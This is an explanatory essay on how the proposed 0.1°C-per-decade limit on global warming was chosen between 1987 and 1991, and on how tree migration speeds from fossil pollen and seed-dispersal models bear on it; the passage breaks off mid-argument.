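# Tolerable rates of climate warming derived from ecosystem adaptation capacity

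## What a limit on the rate of warming is

A limit on the rate of warming is a ceiling on how fast the Earth's average surface temperature may rise. From the late 1980s, scientists and advisory bodies proposed several such ceilings, most often 0.1°C per decade. They wanted to protect ecosystems, especially forests, which they expected to keep up with climate change only if it was slow. In *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, their history of the central clause of the UN climate treaty, Oppenheimer and Petsonk write more generally that natural and social systems both adjust more easily to slow change than to rapid change, but that natural systems are much less able to adjust.

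No climate treaty contains the figure, and limits on total warming have largely replaced it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change [IPCC], 2022), but it sets no limit on the rate of warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming ran at 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025, well above the old proposed limit.

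### Rate limits and level limits

A rate limit is a ceiling on how fast a quantity may change, for example 0.1°C of global warming per decade. A level limit is a ceiling on the total reached, for example 2°C above pre-industrial temperature. Both usually refer to global mean temperature, which is surface temperature averaged over the whole Earth and expressed as a difference from a base period. (For "pre-industrial" the base period is often 1850–1900 in practice, because thermometer records are patchy before then.)

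A limit on the rate of warming differs from a limit on total warming, although faster warming over a fixed time also means more warming. The average rate is the total divided by the number of decades. If the world warms by 2°C over 1,000 years and then stops, the average rate is 0.02°C per decade, a fifth of the proposed ceiling of 0.1°C per decade. If the same warming takes 50 years, the average rate is 0.4°C per decade, four times the ceiling. A 2°C limit on total warming permits both. Warming that continues at exactly 0.1°C per decade reaches 2°C after 200 years and 5°C after 500 without ever exceeding the rate limit.

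A limit on the level of warming brings the rate down to zero in the very long run, because warming has to stop somewhere, whereas a limit on the rate never bounds the total. But over the next fifty years or so, which a forest has to live through, a level limit can allow almost any rate of warming.

Anyone who cares about both the level and the rate of warming therefore has to set a limit for each. In *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century* (Graßl, Kokott and colleagues, 2003), the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) recommended a maximum of 2°C above pre-industrial temperature and a long-term rate of at most 0.2°C per decade. The WBGU called the 2°C limit a "guard rail", meaning a limit set in advance that no acceptable policy path may cross. It estimated that the world had already warmed by 0.6°C, which left 1.4°C. At no more than 0.2°C per decade, that further warming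 would take at least 70 years. The 2°C limit alone would have allowed it to happen in 30 years, provided that warming then stopped. With the stricter rate of 0.1°C per decade, the minimum would have been 140 years. Adding a rate limit to a level limit therefore sets, in effect, the earliest date at which warming may reach that level.

### The bodies behind the limits

The 0.1°C figure came out of the work of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). The UN Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the group after a 1985 conference at Villach, Austria. Each nominated two experts, according to Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*. Jaeger (1988), in *Developing policies for responding to climatic change*, summarised the two 1987 workshops that proposed the figure. Oppenheimer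 helped organise those workshops, so the history he wrote with Petsonk is partly a participant's account.

Franz reports that governments thought the AGGG too narrowly based and preferred a forum that included their own scientists. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded such a forum, the IPCC, in 1988. Governments nominate its scientists, who assess published research on climate change but do not set limits. The AGGG faded out as the IPCC took over. Before it did, Rijsberman and Swart edited *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (1990) for the group. Its publisher, the Stockholm Environment Institute, now describes the report as the key source of the 2°C target.

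Article 2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992, sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate. This limits the level of gases, and so limits temperature only indirectly. The article also covers speed. Countries are to reach the safe level within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production out of danger and allows sustainable economic development. The treaty gives no number for either the level or the speed, which left room for outside experts to propose some.

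WBGU was one of the bodies that tried. The German government set it up in 1992, in the run-up to the Rio summit, where countries signed the convention. WBGU's *Solving the climate dilemma* describes the council as an independent scientific body with nine members, whom the federal cabinet appoints for four-year terms.

### The warming that scientists expected in 1990

The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* predicted that under "business as usual", with few or no steps to limit emissions, global mean temperature would rise by about 0.3°C per decade during the following century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. The best estimate was three times the proposed ceiling of 0.1°C per decade, and the bottom of the range was twice the ceiling. At the best-estimate rate, the world would be about 3°C warmer than in 1990 before the end of the twenty-first century, or roughly 4°C above pre-industrial temperature.

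The IPCC also considered three scenarios with progressively tighter controls on emissions. Its best estimates of warming were about 0.2°C per decade for Scenario B, just above 0.1°C for Scenario C and about 0.1°C for Scenario D. Only Scenario D brought the rate down to the AGGG's figure. Even with emissions frozen at their 1990 level, the IPCC's scientists expected warming of about 0.2°C per decade for the first few decades.

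A limit of 0.1°C per decade was, however, rather generous compared with recent warming. The IPCC estimated that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous hundred years, an average of 0.03 to 0.06°C per decade, so the limit would have allowed warming about two to three times as fast. The proposals for a rate limit responded to a projected danger, and it was not yet clear how much of the observed warming was human-caused. The IPCC's scientists judged that the warming could be largely natural variability, or that natural variability could have hidden part of a larger human effect. They did not expect to detect a human effect unequivocally for a decade or more.

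The IPCC's 1990 report on impacts makes a different comparison. It says the projected warming would come 15 to 40 times faster than past natural changes, and so might exceed the ability of many species to adapt or to disperse into better regions. That conclusion about species doesn't follow from the temperature records alone, because organisms can sometimes keep up with a change faster than any on record, and a change with a precedent can still be ruinous. Long-run averages also hide short bursts. At the end of the last ice age, according to the *Policymakers Summary*, temperatures in the North Atlantic region, mainly in western Europe, rose by several degrees within about a century. Simple tundra ecosystems responded well to the warming out of the ice age. The IPCC's scientists warned that a similarly rapid rise could make more developed ecosystems unstable, which is plausible but needs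 biological evidence to support it.

### Moving, adjusting and evolving

Leaving aside species that simply tolerate the new conditions, living things can respond to a warming climate in three ways.

A species can move when its seeds, larvae or young animals establish themselves beyond the cool edge of the area where it lives, usually towards the poles or uphill, while populations at the warm edge die out. Biologists call this a range shift. No individual has to travel far, and adult plants do not move at all.

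Organisms can adjust within their lifetimes. For example, a tree comes into leaf earlier after a mild winter, and a lizard spends more of the day in the shade. The organism's genes don't change, and the response can be very quick, but each individual can adjust only so much.

They can also evolve. If some members of a population do better in the heat and their offspring inherit the traits that help them, the population becomes more heat-tolerant over generations. How fast this happens depends on how much heritable variation the population starts with and how long a generation lasts.

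Policy documents tend to use "adapt" loosely for any mixture of these responses. A rate limit depends on adaptation capacity, which is the fastest change that a species, an ecosystem or a human institution can follow without serious loss. For a species, the three responses add to one another. Adjustment can keep a population alive while it evolves or while its seeds reach somewhere cooler. An estimate that counts only movement will therefore be too low for species that also adjust or evolve well, by an amount that has to be measured.

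Trees are the usual concern because they seem slow to respond in nearly every way. Many species take decades to produce their first good crop of seed, and most of the seed lands close to the parent, so a forest spreads only a short distance each generation. Long generations also slow evolution. And a tree lives long enough for the climate to change a great deal during its life. A tree that lives for 150 years would experience 1.5°C of global warming at the AGGG's ceiling, but 4.5°C at the rate the IPCC projected in 1990, if that rate lasted that long.

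Forests also support the species that live in them and affect the climate. The IPCC noted that if plant populations, particularly large forests, cannot adjust quickly enough, land ecosystems may release more carbon dioxide on balance, which would add to the warming.

Responding slowly to warming does not necessarily make a species vulnerable, though. A mature tree can live for decades in a climate where its seedlings no longer survive. This makes the loss hard to see while it is happening, but it also gives the species time, and gives foresters time to plant it elsewhere. Evidence that trees lag behind the climate therefore does not by itself show that the lag does serious harm.

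An ecosystem's adaptation capacity is also difficult to speak of because its species respond differently to warming. The IPCC's scientists expected some species to spread and others to decline, changing the structure and composition of ecosystems. A forest's birds, beetles, fungi and trees each move at their own pace, so a single figure for the whole forest represents some of them better than others.

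### From adaptation capacity to emissions

The participants in the 1987 workshops wanted to base targets on historic rates of change and on the expected consequences for ecosystems and society. According to Franz, they planned to translate a target rate of change into targets for emissions. The full argument needs four steps.

1. Measure the adaptation capacity. For 0.1°C per decade the main evidence was about how fast particular species of trees can migrate. The answer comes in units of distance per unit of time (or, for evolution, change per generation), so it is not yet a limit on warming.

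2. Convert that speed into degrees per decade. For a species that moves, this means asking how far it must travel to find a place one degree cooler. A conversion from local to global is also necessary, because no tree experiences the global mean. The IPCC expected land to warm faster than the ocean, and winters in the high northern latitudes to warm by 50 to 100% more than the global average. If a northern forest could stand 0.2°C per decade of winter warming where it grows, the corresponding global limit would be somewhere between 0.1 and 0.13°C.

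3. Decide what share of nature to protect. Species differ, so any given rate will leave some behind. A limit that suits the slowest species might be close to zero, while a limit that suits the average species gives up on a large part of the rest. Biologists can estimate how many species fall on each side of a line. Where to draw it is a question of what losses people will accept. WBGU met the same difficulty with its limit on total warming. Graßl and colleagues wrote that nobody could determine precisely the threshold beyond which damage to the world's natural heritage is unacceptable, and that the science of the day did not allow a strict quantitative derivation of guardrails. They offered a qualitative assessment, drawing on their own expertise, commissioned reports and the literature.

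4. Translate the limit into emissions. Governments can't legislate a temperature, so someone has to work backwards from the warming rate to the concentrations of greenhouse gases that would produce it, and from those to the emissions. In 1990 each link was loose. For the same business-as-usual emissions, the IPCC's highest and lowest model results for the rise in carbon dioxide by 2070 differed by almost a factor of two. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide lay anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with 2.5°C as the best estimate.

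The last step is imprecise, which affects how strict the limit is. The IPCC's figure of about 0.1°C per decade for its tightest scenario was a best estimate. For business as usual, its best estimate was 0.3°C, with a range that ran up to 0.5°C. If the same proportions held for the tightest scenario, which is a rough assumption, warming could have reached about 0.17°C per decade even if every country kept to its emissions plan. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of staying under 0.1°C would have had to aim for a best estimate nearer 0.06°C.

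## How 0.1°C per decade was chosen, 1987 to 1991

The AGGG first met in July 1986, with six members and no budget. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, quotes one member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had mixed feelings about the group because it had "no money and no muscle". Another member, Gordon Goodman, directed the Beijer Institute, which later became the Stockholm Environment Institute. He then got the Rockefeller Brothers Fund to pay for two linked workshops on how governments might respond to climate change. He organised them with two other scientists, George Woodwell, from the Woods Hole Research Center, and Michael Oppenheimer, who worked for the Environmental Defense Fund.

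### Villach and Bellagio, 1987

The first workshop ran from 28 September to 2 October 1987 in Villach, Austria, which had hosted the 1985 conference. Fifty scientists and technical experts from eleven countries discussed what rising greenhouse gas concentrations would mean for different regions. The second workshop, in Bellagio, Italy, from 9 to 13 November, was smaller and dealt with policy. The steering committee met fourteen other people there, including officials from environment departments, weather services and cabinet offices. Agrawala attributes the proposed limits to this second meeting, where scientists and officials were looking for something governments could use.

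Jaeger edited the results into a 53-page report, which the World Meteorological Organization published. In a passage that Franz quotes, the participants thought that long-term targets for the rate of temperature or sea-level change "would be extremely advantageous as a management tool". Several of them told Franz that they had deliberately turned to targets because they wanted yardsticks for government action.

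The participants proposed that global mean temperature should rise by no more than 0.1°C per decade and sea level by no more than 20 to 50 mm per decade. Franz traces the temperature figure mainly to a group of scientists concerned with how fast particular tree species could migrate. The participants then supported this figure with data on how well countries could cope with rising seas.

### Why forests set the limit

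The AGGG's experts chose a rate on the premise that both societies and nature cope more easily with slow change, but that nature has much less room to adjust. Slow change is easier for societies largely because they replace their structures periodically. Some dams and drains, for instance, are built to last 50 to 100 years. If the climate changes slowly, engineers can allow for most of the change when they replace a worn-out structure. If it changes quickly, they have to rebuild early or live with a dam of the wrong size. Unlike forests, societies can pay to rebuild early, and they can also see the change coming and start work before it arrives.

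A rate slow enough for forests should therefore be slow enough for most human activities, so the experts could set the limit by the forests. One exception is farming in developing countries. The Dutch government, which followed the AGGG's work closely, believed that rapid change would be especially hard on it because people there have less money to rebuild early. Coasts are another exception, since submerged land is lost however well people plan. That may be why the participants set a separate limit for sea level.

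The premise that slower warming is always better doesn't give a specific limit, though. It implies only that 0.05°C per decade is better than 0.1°C, which is better than 0.15°C. Choosing a limit requires either showing that losses become much worse above it or deciding how much loss to accept.

The case for 0.1°C per decade depended on the evidence about trees, because the coastal evidence could also have supported a limit of 0.2°C. In 1990 the IPCC projected that under business as usual the sea would rise by about 60 mm per decade, with a range of 30 to 100 mm, and that the world would warm by 0.3°C per decade. The best estimate of sea-level rise was only a fifth above the top of the 20 to 50 mm range proposed at Bellagio, whereas the projected warming was three times the proposed ceiling. If sea-level rise and warming keep the same proportion, the Bellagio range corresponds to warming of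 0.1 to 0.25°C per decade. This conversion is crude, because the oceans respond slowly and the sea goes on rising long after warming slows down.

The coastal limit was a range whose top was two and a half times its bottom, while the temperature limit was a single round figure. This difference is also odd, because nobody knew the migration speed of forests more exactly than the Dutch knew their sea defences. A range of the same relative width around 0.1°C would run from about 0.06 to 0.16°C per decade. The low end is no faster than the upper estimate of warming over the previous hundred years.

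### What the limit would have cost

The participants also estimated the emission cuts needed to meet the limit, after allowing for the cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that governments had just agreed on to protect the ozone layer. To hold warming to 0.2°C per decade, under a scenario for the middle latitudes, countries would have to cut emissions of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide by 50 to 66%, which the participants thought was possible with existing technology. To hold it to 0.1°C per decade, countries might have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 66%.

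The participants listed five ways to make the second cut. Three reduced the burning of fossil fuels, through better energy efficiency, alternative energy sources and a switch to fuels that emit less carbon dioxide. The other two were to reverse deforestation and to dispose of carbon dioxide in the deep ocean. They concluded that the world could meet the 0.1°C goal only "with significant reductions in fossil fuel use", a phrase they italicized.

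They could have recommended a target of 0.2°C per decade, which was within reach of known technology, but they chose one that would have required remaking the world's energy supply. This is fairly good evidence that they did not choose the number for convenience. They may still have wanted a demanding target for other reasons. Agrawala writes that many of them believed in aggressive policy action despite the uncertainties, and people who hold that view may be readier to accept a strict limit. The papers for the Villach workshop also went through peer review only after the conference, which gives some ground for the same worry.

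Agrawala also objects that the recommendations didn't come from the group with the official mandate. The workshops took place under the AGGG's auspices, but many of its members were too busy to have much influence on them. That is true, but Goodman proposed the workshops, and Franz lists Bolin and the Canadian climatologist Ken Hare on the steering committee, so three of the AGGG's six members were involved. The AGGG received the report in late 1987 and formed three working groups to continue the work. It seems fair to treat the number as the AGGG's own, at least from then on.

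### Toronto and Noordwijk

On 23 June 1988, Michael Oppenheimer presented what he called the "Bellagio Report" to the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources (*Testimony of Dr. Michael Oppenheimer*, 1988). At the end of that month, 341 delegates from 46 countries gathered in Toronto for a conference on the changing atmosphere, for which Jaeger had written the background paper. The delegates called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 20% below 1988 levels by 2005.

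That target had almost nothing to do with 0.1°C per decade, and it fell far short of 66%. Franz found several accounts of the target's origin. In one, a working group on energy estimated that better efficiency could deliver a 10% cut and cleaner sources of supply another 10%. In another, environmental organisations pushed the figure through. In a third, it was a compromise between the cut of roughly 60% in the scientists' assessment, which was politically impossible, and the wish of some countries to do nearly nothing. The delegates did adopt the earlier workshops' idea that climate policy should have numerical targets with dates.

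The rate limit was better received in the Netherlands. Dutch officials had read the AGGG's work and thought disastrous climate change was plausible, so they wanted to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at levels that would keep climate change within "tolerable limits". They proposed this to the ministers who met at Noordwijk in November 1989. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, most negotiators accepted it, but some asked for a further assurance that economies would not suffer.

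In the Noordwijk Declaration, the ministers agreed to aim for emissions "consistent with the natural capacity of the planet", and to reach that level within "a time frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally". Negotiators later carried the second phrase almost unchanged into Article 2 of the climate treaty, along with the conditions on food and the economy. The ministers added that, by some estimates, this would require cutting global emissions by more than 50%, close to the Bellagio figure. They also asked the IPCC to report on ways of keeping climate change within tolerable limits.

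Two years after Bellagio, ministers had accepted its reasoning about ecosystems but left out its number. Their phrase "within a time frame" is an awkward way to limit the speed of warming, because it normally means "by a deadline". An early deadline for cutting emissions does slow warming, but if the final concentration of greenhouse gases is fixed, reaching it sooner means faster warming. The phrase limits the rate of warming only if it is understood to mean that the time allowed must be long enough for ecosystems to adapt. Without a number, each government could decide for itself how long that was, and the IPCC's working group on response strategies declined to endorse tolerable rates as a basis for a target.

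### The Stockholm volume of 1990

Meanwhile, Frank Rijsberman and Rob Swart collected draft papers on indicators and targets for one of the AGGG's working groups. The authors discussed the drafts with several additional reviewers at a workshop in Rotterdam from 25 to 27 April 1990. Rijsberman later told DeSmog (2022) that the workshop was small, with about 25 prominent scientists. The participants examined the results, agreed on which indicators and targets to recommend, and wrote the executive summary before leaving. The authors then revised their papers, and the editors made them consistent with one another.

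The targets were a judgement reached by 25 people in three days of discussion, rather than an estimate. That judgement may have been careful, and the outside reviewers will have helped. The participants agreed on the targets while the supporting papers were still in draft, much as at Villach three years earlier. The consensus also doesn't show how widely their individual views ranged, so a reader can't tell how firmly the group held to 0.1°C rather than, say, 0.2°C.

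The Stockholm Environment Institute published Rijsberman and Swart's volume as one of four reports offered as supporting material for the IPCC's work. Agrawala says the set eventually published the Villach and Bellagio recommendations, which included ceilings of 0.1°C of warming and 20 to 50 mm of sea level rise per decade. The experts also added a limit on total warming because, Oppenheimer and Petsonk explain, they had by then looked at a broader set of impacts, including those on coral reefs.

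The volume contains two such limits, 1°C and 2°C above pre-industrial temperature. The scientists thought warming above 1°C might set off "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and cause extensive damage to ecosystems. (A non-linear response is out of proportion to its cause, for example when a little more warming makes a whole reef collapse.) They described 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which they expected the risk of "grave damage to ecosystems" to grow rapidly. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) points out that, on this account, 2°C was not necessarily safe.

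By offering two limits and describing the risk attached to each, the scientists supplied evidence and left more of the decision to governments. They gave only one figure for the rate. If they had given, say, 0.1°C and 0.2°C per decade, and described what each would probably do to forests, readers could have seen much more easily which part of the rate limit was biology and which part was a view about acceptable losses.

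Both level limits applied to "committed" warming. This includes warming that has not happened yet but that existing greenhouse gases will cause in the end, because the oceans take a long time to heat up. A limit on committed warming amounts to a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations, which the scientists also considered as a target in its own right. The usual approximation for the link between the two is

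$$\Delta T = S \log_2 (C/C_0)$$

where $\Delta T$ is the eventual warming, $S$ is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, $C$ is the concentration and $C_0$ is its pre-industrial value, about 280 parts per million. With the IPCC's best estimate of the time, $S$ = 2.5°C, the 1°C limit corresponds to about 370 parts per million and the 2°C limit to about 490. But the IPCC thought that $S$ could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5°C. Over that range, the concentration that matches 2°C runs from about 380 to about 710 parts per million. An exact-looking temperature limit therefore left a great deal open about how much gas the atmosphere could hold.

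$C$ also has to represent all the greenhouse gases together, which requires deciding how much methane is equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. More than thirty years later, when the idea of carbon dioxide equivalent had become universal, Rijsberman recalled that this question had caused the most heated debate of the workshop and that the answer was the workshop's greatest scientific contribution. If he is right, the participants argued less heatedly about the temperature targets.

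Rijsberman also said that the group recognised that unavoidable emissions would probably take the world past 1°C. The formula makes this plausible, because carbon dioxide alone stood at about 354 parts per million in 1990, and methane, CFCs and other gases probably brought the total above 370. The stricter of the two level limits was therefore close to unattainable when the scientists proposed it. Even if warming had held steady at the rate limit of 0.1°C per decade, it would have passed 1°C between about 2030 and 2060, given the IPCC's estimate of 0.3 to 0.6°C of warming over the previous century.

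### The greenhouse marathon

In November 1990, 747 scientists and other experts from 116 countries met in Geneva for the technical sessions of the Second World Climate Conference. They expected that without action the world would warm by 2 to 5°C over the next century, or 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade, a rate they called "unprecedented in the past 10,000 years". They cited this rate as a reason to act, but the long-term goal in their *Conference Statement* (1990) was to halt the build-up of greenhouse gases at a level that would minimise the risks to society and ecosystems, rather than to limit the rate of warming.

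Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer who had brought his country's experience with the sea to the 1987 workshops, and Swart gave a paper at the same conference. It became a guest editorial in *Climatic Change*, *The greenhouse marathon* (Vellinga and Swart, 1991), which compared climate policy to a marathon lasting more than forty years. They argued that the runners needed a goal, a route and a good start to succeed. For the goal, *The greenhouse marathon* quotes the Noordwijk Declaration's passage on letting ecosystems adapt naturally. Its reference list also includes the 1990 Stockholm volume. In *On Record*, a history of temperature targets, Paglia and Isberg note that Vellinga and Swart had co-written parts of that volume, and that their editorial openly presented 2°C as something governments ought to aim for.

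The editorial was easier to find and cite than a workshop report from Geneva or Stockholm because it appeared in a journal. In 2004 the Dutch researchers Rik Leemans and Bas Eickhout, who studied the effects of climate change on ecosystems, criticized the editorial, writing that Vellinga and Swart had set the threshold "arbitrarily".

This is historically a little unfair to Vellinga and Swart, because the rate limit was four years old by then and had come out of a meeting with many participants. But its earlier appearances add little support to it, because they were largely the work of one circle of people repeating and extending their own proposal. Vellinga took part in the 1987 workshops, co-wrote parts of the 1990 volume and then wrote the editorial with Swart, who had edited the volume. Oppenheimer organised the workshops and presented their report to the Senate. A reader who met 0.1°C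 per decade in several documents might have mistaken it for a figure that several groups had reached independently.

The participants had evidence about trees, some supporting evidence about coasts, and a plausible premise about why natural systems were the ones to worry about, which together were enough to make 0.3°C per decade look too fast. I find it much harder to defend the choice of 0.1°C against the charge that it was arbitrary, in the sense that the same reasons would have supported 0.05°C or 0.2°C about as well. The coastal evidence was compatible with both 0.1°C and 0.2°C. Historic rates, which the participants also meant to use, would have suggested a limit lower than 0.1°C. Neither Franz nor Agrawala reports any workshop estimate of how many tree species could keep up at 0.1°C per decade and how many more would fail at 0.2°C.

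Agrawala writes that particular ecosystems may have thresholds, but that even ten years later the scientific basis for a general threshold across natural and socioeconomic systems was questionable. He adds that calling one rate "tolerable" and a faster one "dangerous" is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make. The first objection is strong, because forests, reefs and coastal towns have no obvious reason to fail at the same rate of warming. The second goes too far, because scientists are as entitled as anyone to propose a limit, provided they say which losses they are accepting. Other people can then disagree about those losses without having to dispute the biology.

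The scientists never offered the targets as final, which is their best defence. Rijsberman called the temperature target in the 1990 volume "provisional". He and Swart wrote that scientific uncertainty should not stop governments from acting on the targets, but was a reason to review and adjust them periodically. They also acknowledged that existing estimates were mostly simple extrapolations, which treated the climate as a linear system although it was dynamic and had many surprises. They saw this as a further risk to consider when setting targets, which would tend to make the targets stricter.

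Setting a provisional limit and reviewing it later is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty. Waiting for an exact figure might have taken decades, while the warming went on. A provisional limit also helps researchers decide what to measure next, in this case how fast forests can move. But this approach does not explain why 0.1°C was the starting point, and it depends on somebody carrying out the reviews. The AGGG held its last meeting during the Geneva conference in 1990, months after the Rotterdam workshop, and did no further work.

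## From the speed of migrating trees to a tolerable rate of warming

To convert a tree species' migration speed into a rate of warming, one needs the spatial temperature gradient, which is the fall in temperature per kilometre travelled. Dividing the warming rate by this gradient gives the climate velocity, which is the speed at which a given temperature moves across the land. The species keeps up as long as the climate velocity does not exceed its own speed, so the tolerable rate of warming is

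$$r = v \times g$$

where $r$ is in degrees per decade, $v$ is the migration speed in kilometres per decade and $g$ is the gradient in degrees per kilometre.

If 1°C of warming moves climate zones 100 km towards the pole, $g$ is 0.01°C per kilometre. A species that spreads 100 km per century, or 10 km per decade, can then follow 0.1°C of warming per decade. If the zones move 150 km per degree instead, it can follow only 0.067°C per decade.

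This calculation is a reconstruction, since Franz reports no arithmetic behind the AGGG's figure, and the participants may have reached 0.1°C through less exact reasoning. But the inputs do date from the period. In 1989 the American palaeoecologist Margaret Davis, who reconstructed past forests from fossil pollen, also assumed that range limits would have to move 100 km for each degree. Later authors cite her paper for the claim that common trees disperse less than 100 km per century. A speed of 100 km per century yields 0.1°C per decade.

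But the speeds Davis measured were much lower. Beech and hemlock had extended their ranges northward at an average of 20 to 25 km per century, while greenhouse warming would require about 300 km. At the measured speeds, the formula gives a limit of 0.02 to 0.025°C per decade. According to the IPCC's 1990 estimate, the world had already warmed faster than that over the previous hundred years. Anyone who derives 0.1°C per decade from tree migration therefore has to use one of the highest speeds the evidence supports, or have some other reason to think that trees can fall behind without much harm.

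### How fossil pollen gives a speed

Pollen that lands on a lake sinks into the mud, where its tough coat can last for thousands of years. Palaeoecologists take a core of the mud, date its layers by radiocarbon and calculate the share of pollen in each layer that comes from a particular tree, such as beech. If beech pollen first passes a chosen threshold in a layer 8,000 years old, beech trees were presumably growing nearby by then. With cores from enough lakes, the researchers can draw the edge of the beech's range for each thousand years and divide the distance it moved by the time taken to find its speed.

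The blog post *How fast can trees migrate* (Contemplative Mammoth, 2013) credits Davis and Tom Webb with much of the pioneering work on tree migration. From the 1960s to the 1980s, they mapped how trees spread as the ice sheets retreated and found that each species moved at its own pace and along its own route. Species that had grown together separated and later formed forests in new combinations.

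*Reid's Paradox of Rapid Plant Migration* (Clark, Fastie and colleagues, 1998) gives migration speeds of 150 to 500 metres per year, or 15 to 50 km per century, for trees in Europe and North America. Speeds were highest in the early Holocene, the present warm period, which began about 11,700 years ago. *Natural terrestrial ecosystems* (Street, Semenov and colleagues), a chapter of the IPCC's 1990 report on impacts, gives 10 to 45 km per century, though trees in Britain reached 70 km. One estimate, from western Canada, is as high as 200 km per century.

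If trees must move 100 km for each degree of warming, they can keep up with 0.015 to 0.05°C per decade at the migration rates Clark and colleagues give, and with 0.07°C at the fastest British rate. Only in exceptional cases, such as the Canadian one, can they keep up with 0.1°C or more.

The method has several weaknesses. A few grains of beech pollen may have blown in from trees far away, while a small stand of beeches near the lake may leave too little pollen to pass the threshold. The map of the range therefore depends on the chosen threshold, and neighbouring lakes often give conflicting results. The estimated speed also depends on the type of average used. For spruce in eastern North America, Clark and colleagues report a mean speed of 220 metres per year but a median of 140, because a few bursts of rapid spread raise the mean. A limit based on the mean would be more than 50% higher than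 one based on the median, and the pollen data give no basis for choosing between them.

### Reid's paradox

In 1899 the British botanist Clement Reid noticed that oaks had reached Scotland far sooner than they should have been able to. They had probably travelled 600 miles since the cold drove them out, and Reid reckoned that without outside help this would take something like a million years, but they had had only about 10,000.

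The ecologist J. G. Skellam turned the puzzle into an equation in 1951. If every generation scatters its seed at random around the parent trees, the edge of the population moves forward by

$$X = D\,n\,\sqrt{\ln R_0}$$

where $D$ is the typical distance a seed travels, $n$ is the number of generations and $R_0$ is the number of seeds a tree produces in its life. Skellam assumed 300 generations and ten million seeds per tree. For the oaks to have covered 1,000 km, $D$ must be about 830 metres, yet most acorns land little farther out than the edge of the crown. With a more realistic 30 metres, the oaks would have advanced only 36 km. Producing more seed would hardly help, because the number of seeds enters through the square root of a logarithm. A hundred times as many would add only 13% to the distance.

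Reid suspected that birds occasionally carried acorns a long way, and later mathematics supports the idea that such rare events can set the pace. Clark and colleagues describe the scatter of seed with the function

$$k(x) = \frac{c}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/c)}\,\exp\left(-\left|\frac{x}{\alpha}\right|^{c}\right)$$

which gives the probability density of a seed landing at distance $x$ from its parent. ($\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here only makes the probabilities add up to one.) The parameter $\alpha$ sets the scale of the distances and $c$ sets the shape. When $c$ is 2, this is the familiar bell curve, and very long journeys practically never happen. When $c$ is below 1, the curve has a "fat tail": more seeds drop right beside the parent, but a few go very far. Those few found new colonies well ahead of the main population, and the colonies then scatter seed of their own. In simulations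 with the same average seed distance, the population with the bell curve advances steadily, whereas the one with the fat tail keeps accelerating.

Clark and colleagues calculated from seeds collected on the forest floor that temperate hardwoods should spread at only 1 to 30 metres per year. When they assigned 5% of a red maple's seed to a fat tail of long-distance dispersal, averaging 200 metres, the simulated speeds became comparable to those at which trees spread in the early Holocene. Such long journeys are too rare to measure in a forest plot, so they could only test whether a fat tail was compatible with the seeds they had found. It fitted the oak data better than the red maple data.

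Blue jays bury acorns and beech nuts up to 4 km from the tree, and Clark's nutcracker, a western bird, carries pine seeds as far as 22 km. But Sara Webb calculated in *Potential Role of Passenger Pigeons and Other Vertebrates* (1986) that beech, oak and hickory must have moved at least 6 to 8 km per generation to match the pollen record. The extinct passenger pigeon is an unlikely carrier because it migrated south when the nuts were ripe, and its gizzard would have destroyed most of them. Hickory seems to have spread almost as fast as oak even though, as Clark and colleagues point out, it has no evident long-distance carrier.

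The best direct evidence that trees can move quickly comes from Glacier Bay in Alaska, where the ice withdrew rapidly between 1750 and 1840. Tree rings and seedlings there imply that trees crossed 50 km of newly exposed ground at 300 to 400 metres per year. At 100 km per degree of warming, trees moving at this speed could keep pace with 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade. The trees had the advantage of bare ground, whereas a species moving north today usually has to establish itself under existing forest.

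Fat-tailed seed dispersal explains how trees could have migrated quickly, but it undermines the formula. Clark and colleagues note that if spread accelerates, a maximum speed may not exist. In that case $v$ depends on how long the species has been spreading and on how far a few seeds happen to travel, so no single value is right for the calculation.

### Small populations near the ice

Another answer to Reid is that the trees had a shorter distance to cover. If small groups of them survived the ice age well north of the main population, then speeds estimated from pollen maps are too high, because they assume the trees started farther south than they did.

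McLachlan, Clark and Manos (2005), in *Molecular Indicators of Tree Migration Capacity Under Rapid Climate Change*, tested this with DNA from American beech and red maple. They collected leaves and buds from about 250 trees across the two species' ranges and sequenced parts of the chloroplast genome. In most flowering plants, chloroplast DNA is inherited from the mother plant and not through pollen, so its variants spread only with seeds. It also mutates so slowly that the variants in today's trees almost certainly date from before the end of the ice age. The distribution of the variants therefore records the routes the seeds took.

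Most red maples on formerly glaciated land belong to genetic lineages from the Appalachians and the interior plateaus, not from the Deep South as the pollen maps implied. An important beech lineage in the upper Midwest does not occur in the far south at all. McLachlan and colleagues concluded that both species had survived at low density, perhaps within 500 km of the ice sheet. The northernmost trees also retained nearly half of their species' genetic variants, more than they would have kept if a few founders at a time had spread north over a long distance.

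Starting from the edge of the ice, the two species need to have spread at only 80 to 90 metres per year, less than half the speed in the pollen studies. This figure is a minimum, because it assumes that trees stood right beside the ice at its greatest extent. It also agrees with what is known of living red maples. McLachlan and colleagues use an approximation for fat-tailed spread,

$$C \approx \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{\pi u R_0}{2}}$$

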